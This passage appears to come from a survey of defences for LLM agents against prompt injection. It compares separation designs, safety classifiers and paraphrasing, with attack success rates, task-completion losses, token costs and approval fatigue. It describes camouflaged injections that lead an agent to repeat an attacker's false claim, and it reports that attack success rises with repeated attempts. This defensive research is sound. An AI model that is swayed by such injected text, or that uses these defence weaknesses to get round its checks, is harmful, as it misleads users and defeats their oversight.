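*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for separation. It tested agents that run commands in a shell, where one tool can do almost anything on a computer. Neither Progent nor a check modelled on CaMeL measurably reduced attacks, while a defence built into the model did. The CaMeL version only checked commands and left out the original's interpreter and quarantined model. The researchers limit their conclusion to these adaptations, but it's plausible that a policy does little when the user's task and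 the attacker's need the same very general tool.

Separation also does little for an agent whose only output is text. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested injections that read like ordinary professional writing, such as an analyst's comment that a fund's risk is really low. The attack succeeds if the agent repeats the false conclusion, so there may be no tool call to block. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, barely reduced these attacks:

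| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | Paraphrasing the document first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Paraphrasing probably helped because it removed the commanding tone while keeping the facts. The documents were synthetic and the models small or old, so the exact rates may not carry over. Still, a similar step could make the mail reader less likely to repeat an attacker's claim that Project X is on schedule. A quarantined model must still resist injections to summarize accurately, so better training also helps a separated agent.

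The case for separation is strongest when an attacker can try many times and a single success would do serious harm. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repeated attempts don't make a correct check on who may receive an email more likely to fail. For an agent that only reads public web pages and answers questions, a well-trained model with a filter may be good enough, and it's likely to complete more tasks than a separated design.

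### Failed tasks and tokens

The largest drawback is usually that the agent completes fewer tasks. In the test by Xu and colleagues, CapLite's utility under attack was 21 percentage points below the undefended agent's. The most common reason CapLite failed without an attack, in 43% of cases, was that the small planning model left out a necessary action. A stronger planner would presumably avoid many of these failures, as a reasoning model did with FIDES, but tasks that depend on hidden data would remain difficult.

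Separation doesn't have to use more tokens. CapLite used 17.1k tokens per episode, compared with 28.0k for the undefended agent, partly because its planner writes the whole list of actions at once. But CapLite failed more often than the undefended agent, so it didn't save tokens per completed task. Dividing tokens per episode by utility under attack gives about 59k tokens per completed task for CapLite, 56k for the undefended agent and 344k for CaMeL.

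Other designs need more model calls because they check constantly. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as one without it, because a model wrote the policy and then reconsidered it after each tool call. Its utility under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The extra calls cost money and delay the user, and the delay may matter more in a conversation than in an overnight task.

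### Policies and approvals

Someone also has to decide what the agent may do. An expert can write careful rules for a bank that offers ten fixed services, but a general assistant gets requests that nobody anticipated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app does and can request suitable permissions in advance, whereas an agent's permissions have to follow from the request the user has just typed.

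Letting the model write the policy saves human effort but reintroduces the model's mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' test, Progent's policies let through 676 attacks and reduced utility on ordinary tasks from 59.4% to 43.8%, so they were both too loose and too strict. Fixed rules like CapLite's avoid the model's mistakes but refuse some reasonable requests. For example, if the user asks for the Project X summary to go to "my manager", the request contains no email address, so CapLite has to ask the user to confirm one.

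Xu and colleagues left all such questions unanswered and counted the tasks as failures. Without an attack, these accounted for 84 of CapLite's 1,046 failures. The undefended agent completed the task in 41 of those 84 cases, so answering the questions would probably prevent only some of these failures.

Each question also makes users more likely to start approving everything, a risk that Willison and the CaMeL paper both raised. Someone who has confirmed the manager's address fifty times may not notice when one letter of it changes. Narisetty and colleagues propose counting how often a defence asks for approval, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested how real people respond. Progent's developers simulated a user who approves every policy change, and Narisetty and colleagues report that attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%. That is reassuring for Progent, but where approval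 is the only remaining check, a careless user removes the protection entirely.
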